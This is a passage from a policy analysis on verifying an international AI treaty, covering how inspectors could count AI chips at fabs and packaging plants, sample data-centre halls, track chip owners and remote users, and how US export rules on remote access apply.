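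The time column corresponds to what the IAEA calls timeliness. The agency sets its inspection intervals partly by how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts. It estimates this time at seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. AI chips need no such conversion. A diverted server can start training as soon as it has power, cooling and a network, which a hidden data centre may already have. Most of the delay comes from the training run itself, which gets shorter with more hidden chips.

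With the errors assumed for State A, the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is about 88,000 chips, or 70,000 H100-equivalents. Only one entry in the table is larger, and it would require counting all the country's chips every month. An account based on totals would therefore be too coarse for almost any treaty that limits training, but one based on serial numbers could in principle detect a loss of 79 chips.

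Technical progress shrinks the significant quantity further. Faster hardware reduces the number of physical chips, though not the number of H100-equivalents. For example, 17,000 B200s, which are about twice as fast, could replace 32,000 H100s. Better software reduces both numbers, because developers learn to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If chip speed doubles every $h$ years and the operations needed for a given capability halve every $s$ years, a significant quantity of $N_0$ chips today becomes

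$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{-t/h} \times 2^{-t/s}$$

after $t$ years. With $h$ at two years and $s$ at one, which are round assumptions rather than measurements, 32,000 chips would fall to 500 in four years. The limit on operations would have to fall too, from $10^{26}$ to about $6 \times 10^{24}$, or the treaty would permit ever more capable models. Baker makes the same point about training thresholds, which he thinks states should ideally update as algorithms improve.

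The nuclear precedent is discouraging. The IAEA still sets its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms, although critics cited in Baker's study argue that a state could make a weapon with between an eighth and a half of the agency's significant quantities. Physics has not changed since the agency adopted that figure, whereas a figure for chips could be badly out of date within two years. The parties could instead write the formula into the treaty and let a technical committee revise $p$ and $C$ every year, so that lowering the threshold would not require new negotiations.

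## Monitoring declared chip, memory and packaging plants

State A's production figures came from its own plant managers, so they are of little use if the managers lie. Inspectors can check the figures against the records that the plants keep for their own use. Wafers travel between machines in closed pods of up to 25, and the plant's software logs every step. To go undetected, a false declaration has to match those logs, the suppliers' invoices and the scrap.

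### Following a wafer through the plants

Every useful check also shows inspectors something that a chipmaker would rather keep to itself:

| Measure | What it establishes | What it reveals | How a false report would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count wafers in and out of the fab | Wafers started and finished | How full the fab is | More wafers bought or shipped than declared |
| Compare machine logs with declared starts | Wafers processed | Machine speeds and the number of process steps | More machine passes than the declared wafers need |
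| Witness the scrapping of bad dies | Good dies | Yield | Missing dies, or working dies among the scrap |
| Count memory stacks | A ceiling on chips that use HBM | Memory yield and customers | More chips than the stacks allow |
| Record serial numbers at final test | Working chips, by model | Each designer's volumes | A chip turns up that nobody recorded |
| Seal and follow shipments | Where the chips went | Customers and delivery dates | A broken seal, or a different count on arrival |

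Counting wafers at the loading dock is the easiest of these checks, but the numbers entering and leaving will not match unless inspectors also count the wafers still in production. State A's fab starts 4,000 AI wafers a month and takes about three months to finish each one, so it holds about 12,000 unfinished AI wafers at any time. Fabs also run many wafers only to test their machines, and a manager could record AI wafers as test wafers.

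The lithography machines give a better check. Every wafer passes through them dozens of times, and the machines log each pass. If $E$ is the number of passes in the logs, $L$ the number one wafer needs and $r$ the share that the fab has to repeat, the number of wafers is

$$W = \frac{E}{L(1+r)}$$

Suppose each of State A's wafers needs 40 passes and the fab repeats 3 percent of those passes. The declared 48,000 wafers would require about 1.98 million passes. If the logs recorded 2.4 million, the fab would have processed about 58,000 wafers, or 10,000 more than it declared.

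This works for a line that makes only AI chips. In a mixed fab, the manager could keep the total right and label AI wafers as phone wafers. But the logs also record which masks each machine used, and every design has its own set of these quartz plates, which carry the pattern. Inspectors can also look at the wafers. A lithography machine usually exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. One H100 die nearly fills that field, while eight phone processors fit in it, so inspectors can see the difference without studying the circuits. If a designer builds an AI chip from many small dies, the wafers will look more ordinary, and inspectors will have to follow the dies to the packaging plant.

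A plant can forge its logs, so the inspectorate would want its own sealed counters on the lithography machines. Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes many of the light sources, has sold service contracts priced by the laser pulse, so an outside company already meters how much some of these machines run.

If the plant refuses access to its logs, inspectors can use a cruder method that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests, which is to estimate the fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Ten machines that each handle 200 wafers an hour and run 70 percent of the time could make about 307,000 wafers a year if each wafer needs 40 passes. That is more than six times what State A declared, so inspectors could not use this limit to detect 10,000 hidden wafers.

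A fab has more room to lie about its yield. State A's fab makes 4.32 million dies a year and reports 40 percent of them as good. If it reported 35 percent, it would hide 216,000 good dies a year, enough for 97,200 working chips if State A could find the memory. Inspectors could detect this by checking the scrap. Plants saw each wafer on a sheet of film, remove the dies that passed the test and leave the others behind, so the gaps on the film show how many dies were taken. If the plant leaves the 216,000 good dies on the film to collect later, inspectors can retest a random sample of the scrap. About 7.7 percent of it would work, and a sample of 38 dies would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one good one. Some correctly rejected dies also work to some degree, so inspectors would need the plant's pass mark and a larger sample. After the retest, they would watch the plant crush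 the remaining scrap.

Memory plants need a different counting point. They make ordinary DRAM and DRAM for HBM on much the same equipment, but the dies for stacking also get vertical channels for the wiring between layers. Inspectors would count from that step through to the tested stacks. State A's 5 million stacks were enough for 625,000 packages, so a packaging plant that declared fewer packages would have to show inspectors the leftover stacks. This check does not work for AI chips without HBM.

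At final test, the plant powers on each packaged chip to check whether it works. Chips usually also carry an electronic identity, which is harder to copy than a printed number, and inspectors should record both. The 62,500 packages that fail in State A contain 125,000 dies and half a million memory stacks, some of them reusable. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues addresses this by treating defective chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction, and by banning salvaging parts without permission. Final test may take place at another company's site. King Yuan Electronics of Taiwan, for example, tests many of Nvidia's chips, so a list of only fabs and packaging plants would miss some test sites.

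Inspectors then watch workers pack the crates and put numbered seals on them, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Under the draft agreement, the state gives at least 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, and inspectors may observe it. Baker adds that the receiving warehouse could have to keep chips for a minimum period, because otherwise the operator could always claim that the chip an inspector asked for had just left.

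### What the published proposals ask for

The proposals leave most of these procedures to be worked out. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues has the widest coverage, since it applies both to plants that make AI chips and to plants that could. Monitoring starts with fabrication and includes HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. The methods and the definition of an AI chip plant would go in an annex that does not exist yet.

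The article's main sanction is that a plant must stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot monitor it, and may resume only when the treaty's technical body accepts the monitoring arrangements. This gives an honest state a strong reason to open its plants. It does less to restrain a state that refuses, because someone still has to check that the plant has stopped. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete production ban would require monitoring to establish that plants have closed or make only other kinds of chips.

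Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips, which wear out or become obsolete within a few years while a fab can go on producing. Parties can normally sell each other chips, but sales of AI chipmaking equipment need the consent of every member of the executive council, at first the United States and China. Since the rule also covers sales within a country, the Chinese toolmaker Naura would need American consent to supply SMIC's AI lines, and Applied Materials would need Chinese consent to supply Intel's. Both governments seem very unlikely to agree to that in 2026. Scher and colleagues also suggest that extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines be among the first things monitored. That would cover TSMC, Samsung and Intel but miss SMIC, which makes Huawei's dies without them.

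Scher and Thiergart rate how feasible each measure is and how long it would take to design and put in place:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of production plants | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs | High | Under 1 year |
| Shared export controls | High | Under 2 years |
| Chain of custody for components | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Tracking of raw materials and machine parts | Medium | 1–3 years |

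Scher and Thiergart use "high" to mean that they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" to mean that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. Fab monitoring would include human inspectors, cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees. In a chain of custody, each company documents every transfer and every period of storage, so that a part always has a named holder. The likely reason this is harder than putting inspectors into a fab is that cutting-edge AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabs, by their count, whereas the components pass through a great many companies. Scher and Thiergart also assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so their ratings are best read as estimates of the engineering work once governments have agreed. They say they have low confidence in most of the ratings.

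Annex G of Baker is organised by ways of cheating, which makes it the most practical of the proposals for an inspector. Baker would detect under-reported output at a declared fab using instruments on the machines or their power supply, records of the materials the fab buys, and permanent monitoring at the gates. To detect hidden machines, inspectors would compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms, and watch for machine parts coming in. A fab that cheated in either way would have to get past several independent checks. Baker chose mostly methods already used in nuclear arms control and does not present the annex as a policy recommendation. The comparison with arms control is probably weakest for the instruments, because chipmakers are reluctant to let anyone attach a device to a machine that costs tens of millions of dollars and runs day and night.

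Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) focus on a later stage in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Their leading scheme for regulating AI development would install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and set up one data centre, checked by all sides, for confidential computations. They argue that strict governance of even one part of the AI value chain can be useful. But this hardware can check only the chips it is attached to, so a state with an unrecorded production line could keep that line's chips outside the scheme. The parties could use the count of chips from the plants to work out how many the hardware should cover.

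### Missile counting at the gates of Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union showed that inspectors can monitor a factory's output without seeing how the factory works. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, both gave up a class of missiles. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and went on assembling the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside. Up to thirty American inspectors therefore lived next to the plant and watched its gates for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

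The inspectors had no right to enter the production halls. They could patrol the perimeter, and Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile. At Votkinsk they could also have a few missile canisters opened each year. The X-ray machine showed enough of a missile for inspectors to tell one type from the other. Even this limited access led to a dispute in early 1990 over how to operate the new machine. The Soviet side sent several missiles through the gate without a scan during the dispute, which took the two governments some weeks to settle.

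Monitoring a packaging plant could work in much the same way. Inspectors at the exit would record every AI chip and check that the crates contained no others. At a fab, a camera just sharp enough to measure the dies on a wafer would take the place of the X-ray.

However, chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles. A pod of 25 State A wafers is roughly the size of a microwave oven and holds enough good dies for about 400 working AI chips. The Americans at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small for a missile stage, but inspectors at a chip plant would have to screen cars, bags and several thousand employees at every change of shift. Chipmakers already search staff to protect their own secrets, which helps. A state could also install undeclared chips in a server room next to the production line and run them there, so inspectors would need to check the rest of the site occasionally as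 well as count what leaves through the gate.

Staffing would be manageable. Thirty inspectors at each of 20 fabs would be 600 people, and adding memory, packaging and test plants might double that. The IAEA covers more than 700 nuclear facilities with a few hundred inspectors, but it does not keep a permanent team at most of them.

### The chipmakers' objection

Chipmakers will object that inspectors could learn trade secrets that competitors would value highly. Some of a foundry's secrets belong to its customers. Nvidia and AMD both use TSMC, for example, and neither wants the other to know how much it has ordered. Process recipes are even more valuable, and yield shows how well a company has mastered them. China has another concern, because a list of the machines in SMIC's fabs would show the US government where its export controls had failed.

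Chipmakers have resisted less intrusive requests for data than a treaty would involve. In September 2021, during a worldwide shortage, the US Commerce Department asked them for data on stocks, orders and customers. TSMC replied but said it had disclosed nothing about individual customers. In 2023 the department told applicants for factory subsidies to provide financial forecasts with expected yields, capacity use and prices for each type of wafer. Korean companies complained, but Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all later accepted awards, the largest being TSMC's $6.6 billion. Chipmakers will apparently show a foreign government sensitive figures if the reward is large enough, although a forecast for a new plant reveals less than the test records of a running one.

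One reply to the objection is managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows during challenge inspections. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a few rooms at random. Similarly, IAEA inspectors have been able since the 1980s to enter the centrifuge halls of uranium enrichment plants at short notice, but they keep to an agreed route so that they learn little about the centrifuges' design. Baker points out that inspectors have verified nuclear agreements without access to much of the valuable research behind centrifuges, missiles and bombers. But a cover that hides a trade secret can also hide an undeclared machine, so a host that covers something should have to satisfy inspectors in some other way, for instance by letting them measure its power supply.

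The inspectorate can also collect counts without taking process data out of the plant. A sealed counter on a lithography machine needs to report only the number of passes, not the exposure settings or the order of the steps. For the log comparison, inspectors could run an agreed program on a computer that stays inside the plant and take away only the result. Wasil and colleagues recommend the same principle for checking AI training, giving inspectors enough access to rule out a violation but not enough to see the details of the work. This approach would still reveal the yield. If the parties counted only good dies and not wafers, the yield would stay hidden, but a fab could then make up its yield undetected.

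The parties could also agree on inspectors from countries with no advanced chip industry and let the host reject individuals, as states can under IAEA safeguards. This would ease fears of commercial spying more than fears of government spying. The latter have some basis, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. Swiss inspectors would hardly reassure China if the US government ended up with their data, so the rules on who may read the plant files matter more than the inspectors' nationality. Neutral inspectors would also know less, because most people who can tell whether a fab's logs make sense have worked for one of the companies they would be inspecting.

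### Foreign-owned fabs as a second source

Besides the yield data that a foreign-owned fab sends to its parent company, inspectors could use records from the toolmakers that built the fab's machines. The toolmakers' engineers record how long each machine has run and which parts they replaced, and some parts wear out roughly in proportion to the number of wafers processed. If a fab used 30 percent more of those parts than its declared output would explain, inspectors would have good reason to visit. To understate output, the host country would then need help from toolmakers in several countries as well as from the parent company.

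Service records are scarcest for the plants where they would be most useful. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from China's advanced domestic fabs after the export controls of October 2022, so outsiders probably have much better service records for SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi than for the SMIC lines that make Huawei's dies.

The host may also forbid the release of the records. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. In October 2025 Beijing also prohibited organisations and individuals in China from supplying information to TechInsights, whose engineers had taken Huawei's chips apart. The owner state may also restrict release. South Korea, for example, limits the transfer abroad of what it calls national core technologies, including advanced memory processes. A treaty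 would therefore need both states' advance consent to release production and service records to the inspectorate. If either state then withheld them, inspectors could treat the fab's declaration as incomplete.

### What American licences required of fabs in China

The United States has already run something like a monitoring scheme for foreign-owned fabs in China, although its purpose was to control machinery. Under the "validated end-user" programme, which began in 2007, the US government let vetted plants receive listed American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The plants had to keep records of how they used the goods and accept visits by American officials. But in 2008 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the US and Chinese governments had not agreed on how to conduct those visits.

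SK Hynix's Wuxi plant and Samsung's Xi'an plant joined the programme, which gave them standing permission to bring in restricted tools after the 2022 controls. On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would end this status for Samsung and SK Hynix on 31 December. The decision included the Dalian plant SK Hynix had bought from Intel, and TSMC's Nanjing fab lost its status on the same date. The department expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result. It said it intended to approve what the plants needed to keep running, but not to expand or upgrade their technology.

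Shortly before the deadline, Washington replaced the standing permissions with annual licences for 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix got theirs in December 2025, and TSMC confirmed on 1 January that its Nanjing plant had one too. According to press reports on the American proposal, the companies would have to list in advance the exact quantities of equipment, parts and materials each site needed for the year. As a condition of the subsidies for their American factories, the three companies also accepted a limit of 5 percent over ten years on the expansion of their advanced plants in China.

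The US government can learn a good deal from such lists about which machines a plant has and whether it is growing. But neither side has made public any requirement to report how many wafers the plant makes. An inspectorate could try to estimate output from the spare parts listed, but the estimate would be unreliable, because a company that can apply only once a year, and has seen the US government withhold tools for Dalian, has good reason to request more parts than it expects to use.

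## Verifying how much computing capacity is installed and who holds it

Inspectors at the plants can record every AI chip made after an agreement starts, but companies will already have sold millions of chips by then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. Plant inspections would miss these existing chips because they would not pass through a monitored plant again.

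Newer and faster chips will soon provide most of the world's computing power, but Scher and colleagues argue that old chips still matter because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If 0.1% of 20 million H100-equivalents went unmonitored, those 20,000 could reach their draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations in about 35 hours. They also doubt that voluntary registration would work, since some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding chips back.

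### From first declaration to retirement

The host state would begin with a baseline declaration listing every site that has AI chips on a fixed date, the number of chips of each model, and their serial numbers. The parties first have to decide the size below which a site can be left out. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to memory as well as speed, so a group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total also needs monitoring. Fourteen of Nvidia's H20s, at 96 gigabytes each, would exceed that limit, although their combined speed is only about that of two H100s. Chips in different buildings count as one group if they share a fast connection.

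Inspectors could compare the declaration with the chip designers' sales records, but these often don't show who ends up holding the chips. Epoch AI notes that designers book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Inspectors would also need delivery records from the assemblers and any later dealers. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace, because the last accurate record may list a front company in another country.

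The inspectorate would then turn the declaration into a registry, with one entry for each chip showing its model, hall, owner and operator. Every sale, move or repair would change the entry. Governments may object that a full list of halls would give saboteurs a list of targets. A state could instead deposit an encrypted list that it cannot alter later, and unlock only the entries for halls that inspectors choose to visit. But with most entries locked, inspectors could not search the whole list for a serial number that appears in two halls.

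Chips in storage need their own category because they count towards the stock but are not computing anything. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run, so inspectors can see that chips stacked on a table are idle. Inspectors could seal the storeroom and check the seal on their next visit. According to Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras partly so that they can verify the same material less often.

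Seals are less practical in a working data centre, where technicians keep replacing parts. Meta reported that faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions in a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a hall of 3,200 chips would have a fault about every two days, and its operator could hardly wait for an inspector each time. Cameras at the doors and a log of spare parts would suit such a hall better. The operator would keep the failed chips until inspectors collected them and could check them against the log.

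The inspectorate would recount the chips at intervals that depend on how quickly someone could do damage with hidden chips. When a chip is retired, an inspector would read its electronic identity, watch it being crushed and close its entry. State A, a hypothetical country that retires 90,000 chips a year, could collect old chips at a few depots and have them destroyed every three months, so that inspectors would not have to travel for each broken server.

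### How many halls to inspect

Visiting every hall would be slow and expensive, so inspectors would choose some at random. Suppose a state declares $N$ halls and has falsified $d$ of them, for instance by moving the chips to a secret site and leaving dummy servers behind. If inspectors visit $n$ halls, each false hall has a chance of $1 - n/N$ of escaping a visit. The chance that all $d$ escape is roughly that figure multiplied by itself $d$ times. Setting it equal to $\beta$, the chance of failure that the inspectorate is willing to accept, gives

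$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^d = \beta \quad \text{and therefore} \quad n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/d}\right)$$

With 400 halls, 10 of them false, and a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula gives 82.3, so inspectors must check 83 halls. The answer depends heavily on how many halls are false:

| False halls among 400 | Visits for a 90% chance | Visits for a 95% chance |
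|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 380 |
| 2 | 274 | 311 |
| 5 | 148 | 181 |
| 10 | 83 | 104 |
| 40 | 23 | 29 |

The inspectorate does not know $d$. *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IAEA, which uses the same formula, sets $d$ to the number of items a state would have to divert to obtain one significant quantity. With a limit of $10^{26}$ operations and 90 days before discovery, a significant quantity is 32,000 H100-equivalents. If each of the 400 halls holds 3,200, a state would have to empty ten of them, and 83 visits are enough. A state that emptied only five would escape detection about three times in ten, but it would have too few chips to complete a prohibited run within 90 days.

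Under the stricter limit of $10^{24}$ operations, a significant quantity is only 320 H100-equivalents, or a tenth of one hall. Inspectors would then have to visit all 400 halls, but they could use the same formula to sample the chips within each one. If 320 of a hall's 3,200 chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 23 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 90 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. For the whole country, that comes to 9,200 chips out of 1.28 million. Most of the work would be travelling to the halls and getting access.

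The IAEA's formula is an approximation that slightly overestimates the number of visits needed. It treats each false hall's chance of escaping detection as independent of the others, but inspectors never visit the same hall twice in a round, which makes the true chance of detection a little higher. In the example, an exact calculation requires 82 visits instead of 83. According to Lee and colleagues, the IAEA adopted the approximation in the early 1990s so that inspectors could use pocket calculators. They recommend the exact method, which gave smaller samples for a fuel plant's stock. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* examines the same difference for the IAEA. The difference hardly matters for data centres, and the formula's other assumptions can cause much larger errors.

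The worst of these assumptions is that all the halls are the same size. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989), by two IAEA statisticians, states that the corresponding assumption about nuclear items is generally untrue, and it is plainly untrue of data centres. Suppose that ten of the 400 halls hold 64,000 H100-equivalents each and the other 390 hold about 1,640 each, which leaves the total unchanged. A state could then get its 32,000 H100-equivalents by taking half the chips from one large hall. If inspectors still chose 83 halls at random, they would have only a 21 percent chance of visiting that hall.

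Inspectors could fix this by treating large and small halls separately. They would visit all ten large halls and check serial numbers in each. To get 32,000 chips from the small halls, a state would have to empty 20 of them, so the formula requires 43 visits there. The total is 53 visits, 30 fewer than before, with a much better chance of detecting the missing chips. A state intent on cheating would start with the largest sites. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models a nuclear operator who does this, taking all the material from as few items as possible.

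The formula also assumes that an inspector who enters a false hall will notice. A convincing set of dummy servers might fool half the inspectors. If each visit to a false hall reveals the fraud with probability $q$, the number of visits becomes

$$n = \frac{N\left(1 - \beta^{1/d}\right)}{q}$$

If $q$ is one half, inspectors need 165 visits instead of 83. A state could also take a few chips from each of many halls. If it removed 320 from each of 100 halls, inspectors who only glanced at the racks would probably see nothing wrong. But checking 23 serial numbers in each of ten randomly chosen halls would give them a better than 90 percent chance of finding a missing chip, because so many halls would be short.

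The inspectorate must also prevent a state from refilling a hall after learning that inspectors are coming. With two weeks' notice, the state could truck in 400 eight-chip servers from a hall that inspectors had not chosen. The registry makes this harder because the servers' serial numbers would be registered to the other hall. The inspectorate could also announce which halls it will visit only a day ahead and forbid transfers until the visits are over.

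A sample of declared halls, however large, cannot reveal a hall that the state never declared. In the formula, $N$ counts only declared halls. Finding undeclared halls takes other methods, such as intelligence and satellite imagery.

### Five parties to one chip

A count by hall gives the installed capacity in each host state, but the host may neither own the chips nor use them. Consider an imaginary Blackwell chip in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia:

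| Party | In this example | Evidence it could give inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | A financing company in Singapore | Invoices and serial numbers |
| Data-centre operator | A Malaysian company | The chip's place in the hall, power use, customer records |
| Host state | Malaysia | Import records and access to the building |
| Owner state | The United States, home of the financing company's ultimate parent | The parent's accounts |
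| Remote user | An AI developer in Beijing | Rental contracts and records of its work |

The United States government recognised this problem in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced and has now rescinded. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department changed its programme for trusted data centres because different companies may own the building, own the chips, guard the site, manage computer security and use the computing power. The registry needs a separate field for each of the five parties in the table, since states would interpret a single "holder" field differently.

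A chip's legal owner and host change fairly rarely, but its remote user can change within minutes, and one chip may serve hundreds of customers in a day. A registry would therefore have to record how many chip-hours each large customer rents, rather than name a single user for each chip. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours, an average of only 822 chips over the year, yet in those 30 days it could perform about $10^{25}$ operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty. A rule on remote users should therefore limit the peak number of chips or total operations, not the annual average.

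Inspectors would also have to rely more on what the operator tells them, because they can see whether a chip is in the rack but not who is using it. Scher and Thiergart describe a basic registry in which operators record the type, size and project of each job, though they think an operator could probably falsify it. Banks and some cloud companies already run checks on their customers, which Scher and Thiergart consider a step towards such a registry but unlikely to be suitable for verifying a treaty.

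### What Epoch AI can and cannot count

Epoch AI has published the most complete public estimates of who owns AI chips and who uses them. Its AI Chip Owners explorer, released in April 2026, starts from estimates of chip sales and divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. It estimates that companies in mainland China owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. With a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, those shares amount to more than 14 million for the five American companies and about 1 million for the Chinese companies.

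The American figure counts chips owned by five companies, including those they keep in other countries, and leaves out smaller American owners such as the cloud company CoreWeave. It is therefore not an estimate of the chips in the United States. Epoch AI does not estimate where the chips are located, and its separate list of large data centres covers only a minority of the chips. The best public data therefore provide no usable national total for a treaty that caps installed capacity by host state.

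Epoch AI also defines ownership loosely, based on which companies control the chips rather than on strict legal or financial tests. It may attribute chips to a technology company even if outside investors own part of the data centre, as they do at some of xAI's sites. It counts chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's. It uses "China" to mean companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese government. An inspectorate could use this definition for a first estimate, but two states could easily disagree about who controls a jointly owned site.

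Estimates of China's computing capacity depend heavily on which chips are counted. The original 5 percent figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI now shows as a separate category. Adding its central estimate for them would raise the Chinese total from about 1 million H100-equivalents to about 1.7 million. That total would still exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million includes rented chips, but ChinaTalk also used different methods, so the difference of 1.1 million is not an estimate of how much capacity Chinese companies rent.

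Large buyers are easier to trace than small ones. Nearly a quarter of the world's computing power, almost 5 million H100-equivalents, is held outside the five American companies and China. It belongs to xAI, dozens of smaller cloud companies, research laboratories, ordinary businesses and projects backed by foreign governments, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". The sovereign AI projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies rather than governments seem to own most of their chips. A registry would add most to what outsiders already know about this group of owners, which is also the largest the inspectorate would have to deal with.

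Epoch AI's totals can overstate the capacity that is running because they include some chips that are still at an assembler or waiting for installation, which can take months.

In September 2026 Epoch AI added estimates of use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
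|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, about 30 percent of the implied world stock. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing capacity they use, so a list of owners would barely show two of the three largest users. The explorer covers no Chinese developers, so Epoch AI has no comparable estimate of Chinese use.

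The ranges are widest, relative to the medians, for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips among AI research, advertising and cloud customers. No rental contract or change of ownership records that division. To learn how many chips Google DeepMind uses, inspectors would have to see Google's internal schedules, which are more sensitive than a list of serial numbers.

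Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from the electrical power the company says it uses. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, which Epoch AI converted into 103,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power rose roughly ninefold and computing capacity seventeenfold, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. An inspectorate that estimated a site's capacity from its power supply could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly two if it assumed the wrong generation of chips.

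### The American rule on remote users

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If so, a count of only the chips inside China would have to be increased by a third at the end of 2026, and by half at the end of 2027, to give the total capacity available to Chinese companies.

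Until recently, American export rules seemed to let a Chinese company rent an H100 in Malaysia even though it could not lawfully buy one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had advised that renting out computing power did not count as exporting, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In January 2026 BIS closed part of this gap when it set terms for selling some chips to China. The terms, published in the Federal Register, require the buyer to screen its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

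A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires an exporter to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or one of about twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is covered even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore.

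The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of its operations. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}$$

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is equivalent to 758 H100s if each of those chips has a TPP of about 36,000. This is 47 times the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored chips, and 758 H100s would need about 38 days to perform $10^{24}$ operations. BIS evidently wants to stop companies from building large models on rented chips, not to account for every chip they use.

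A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of ten sites. To prevent this, BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which Holland & Knight describes as sites that a network joins into a single pool. Ten sites that train one model together would count as linked, but ten that separately answer questions from the customer's users might not, even though the customer would still have 7,000 chips. The draft treaty has a similar test but sets a threshold that an inspector could measure, 25 gigabits a second between machines.

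National Law Review points out that the duty continues after the sale. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Nobody yet knows how many will apply, drop their Chinese customers or do neither.

Lawyers already describe the ownership test in different ways. In the summaries by National Law Review and Holland & Knight, the test depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a wider test that also covers companies under Chinese ownership or control. A Singaporean firm in which Chinese investors hold 40 percent and appoint most of the board could fall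 outside the first test but be covered by the second. Holland & Knight adds that a data centre may also need a licence when a customer with no Chinese parent is training a model for a Chinese company. The Chinese company is then a sixth party, behind the remote user.

The restriction's start date is also disputed. Since October 2023, American rules have forbidden exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this always included chips abroad that a Chinese company mainly uses, which Holland & Knight interprets as using more than half of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this will surprise many companies in Asia that believed they were complying. BIS also left "remote access" undefined in the new rule. A government and its own exporters can read "for an entity" differently for three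 years, so the parties to a treaty would benefit from defining exactly when a chip counts as being used for somebody.

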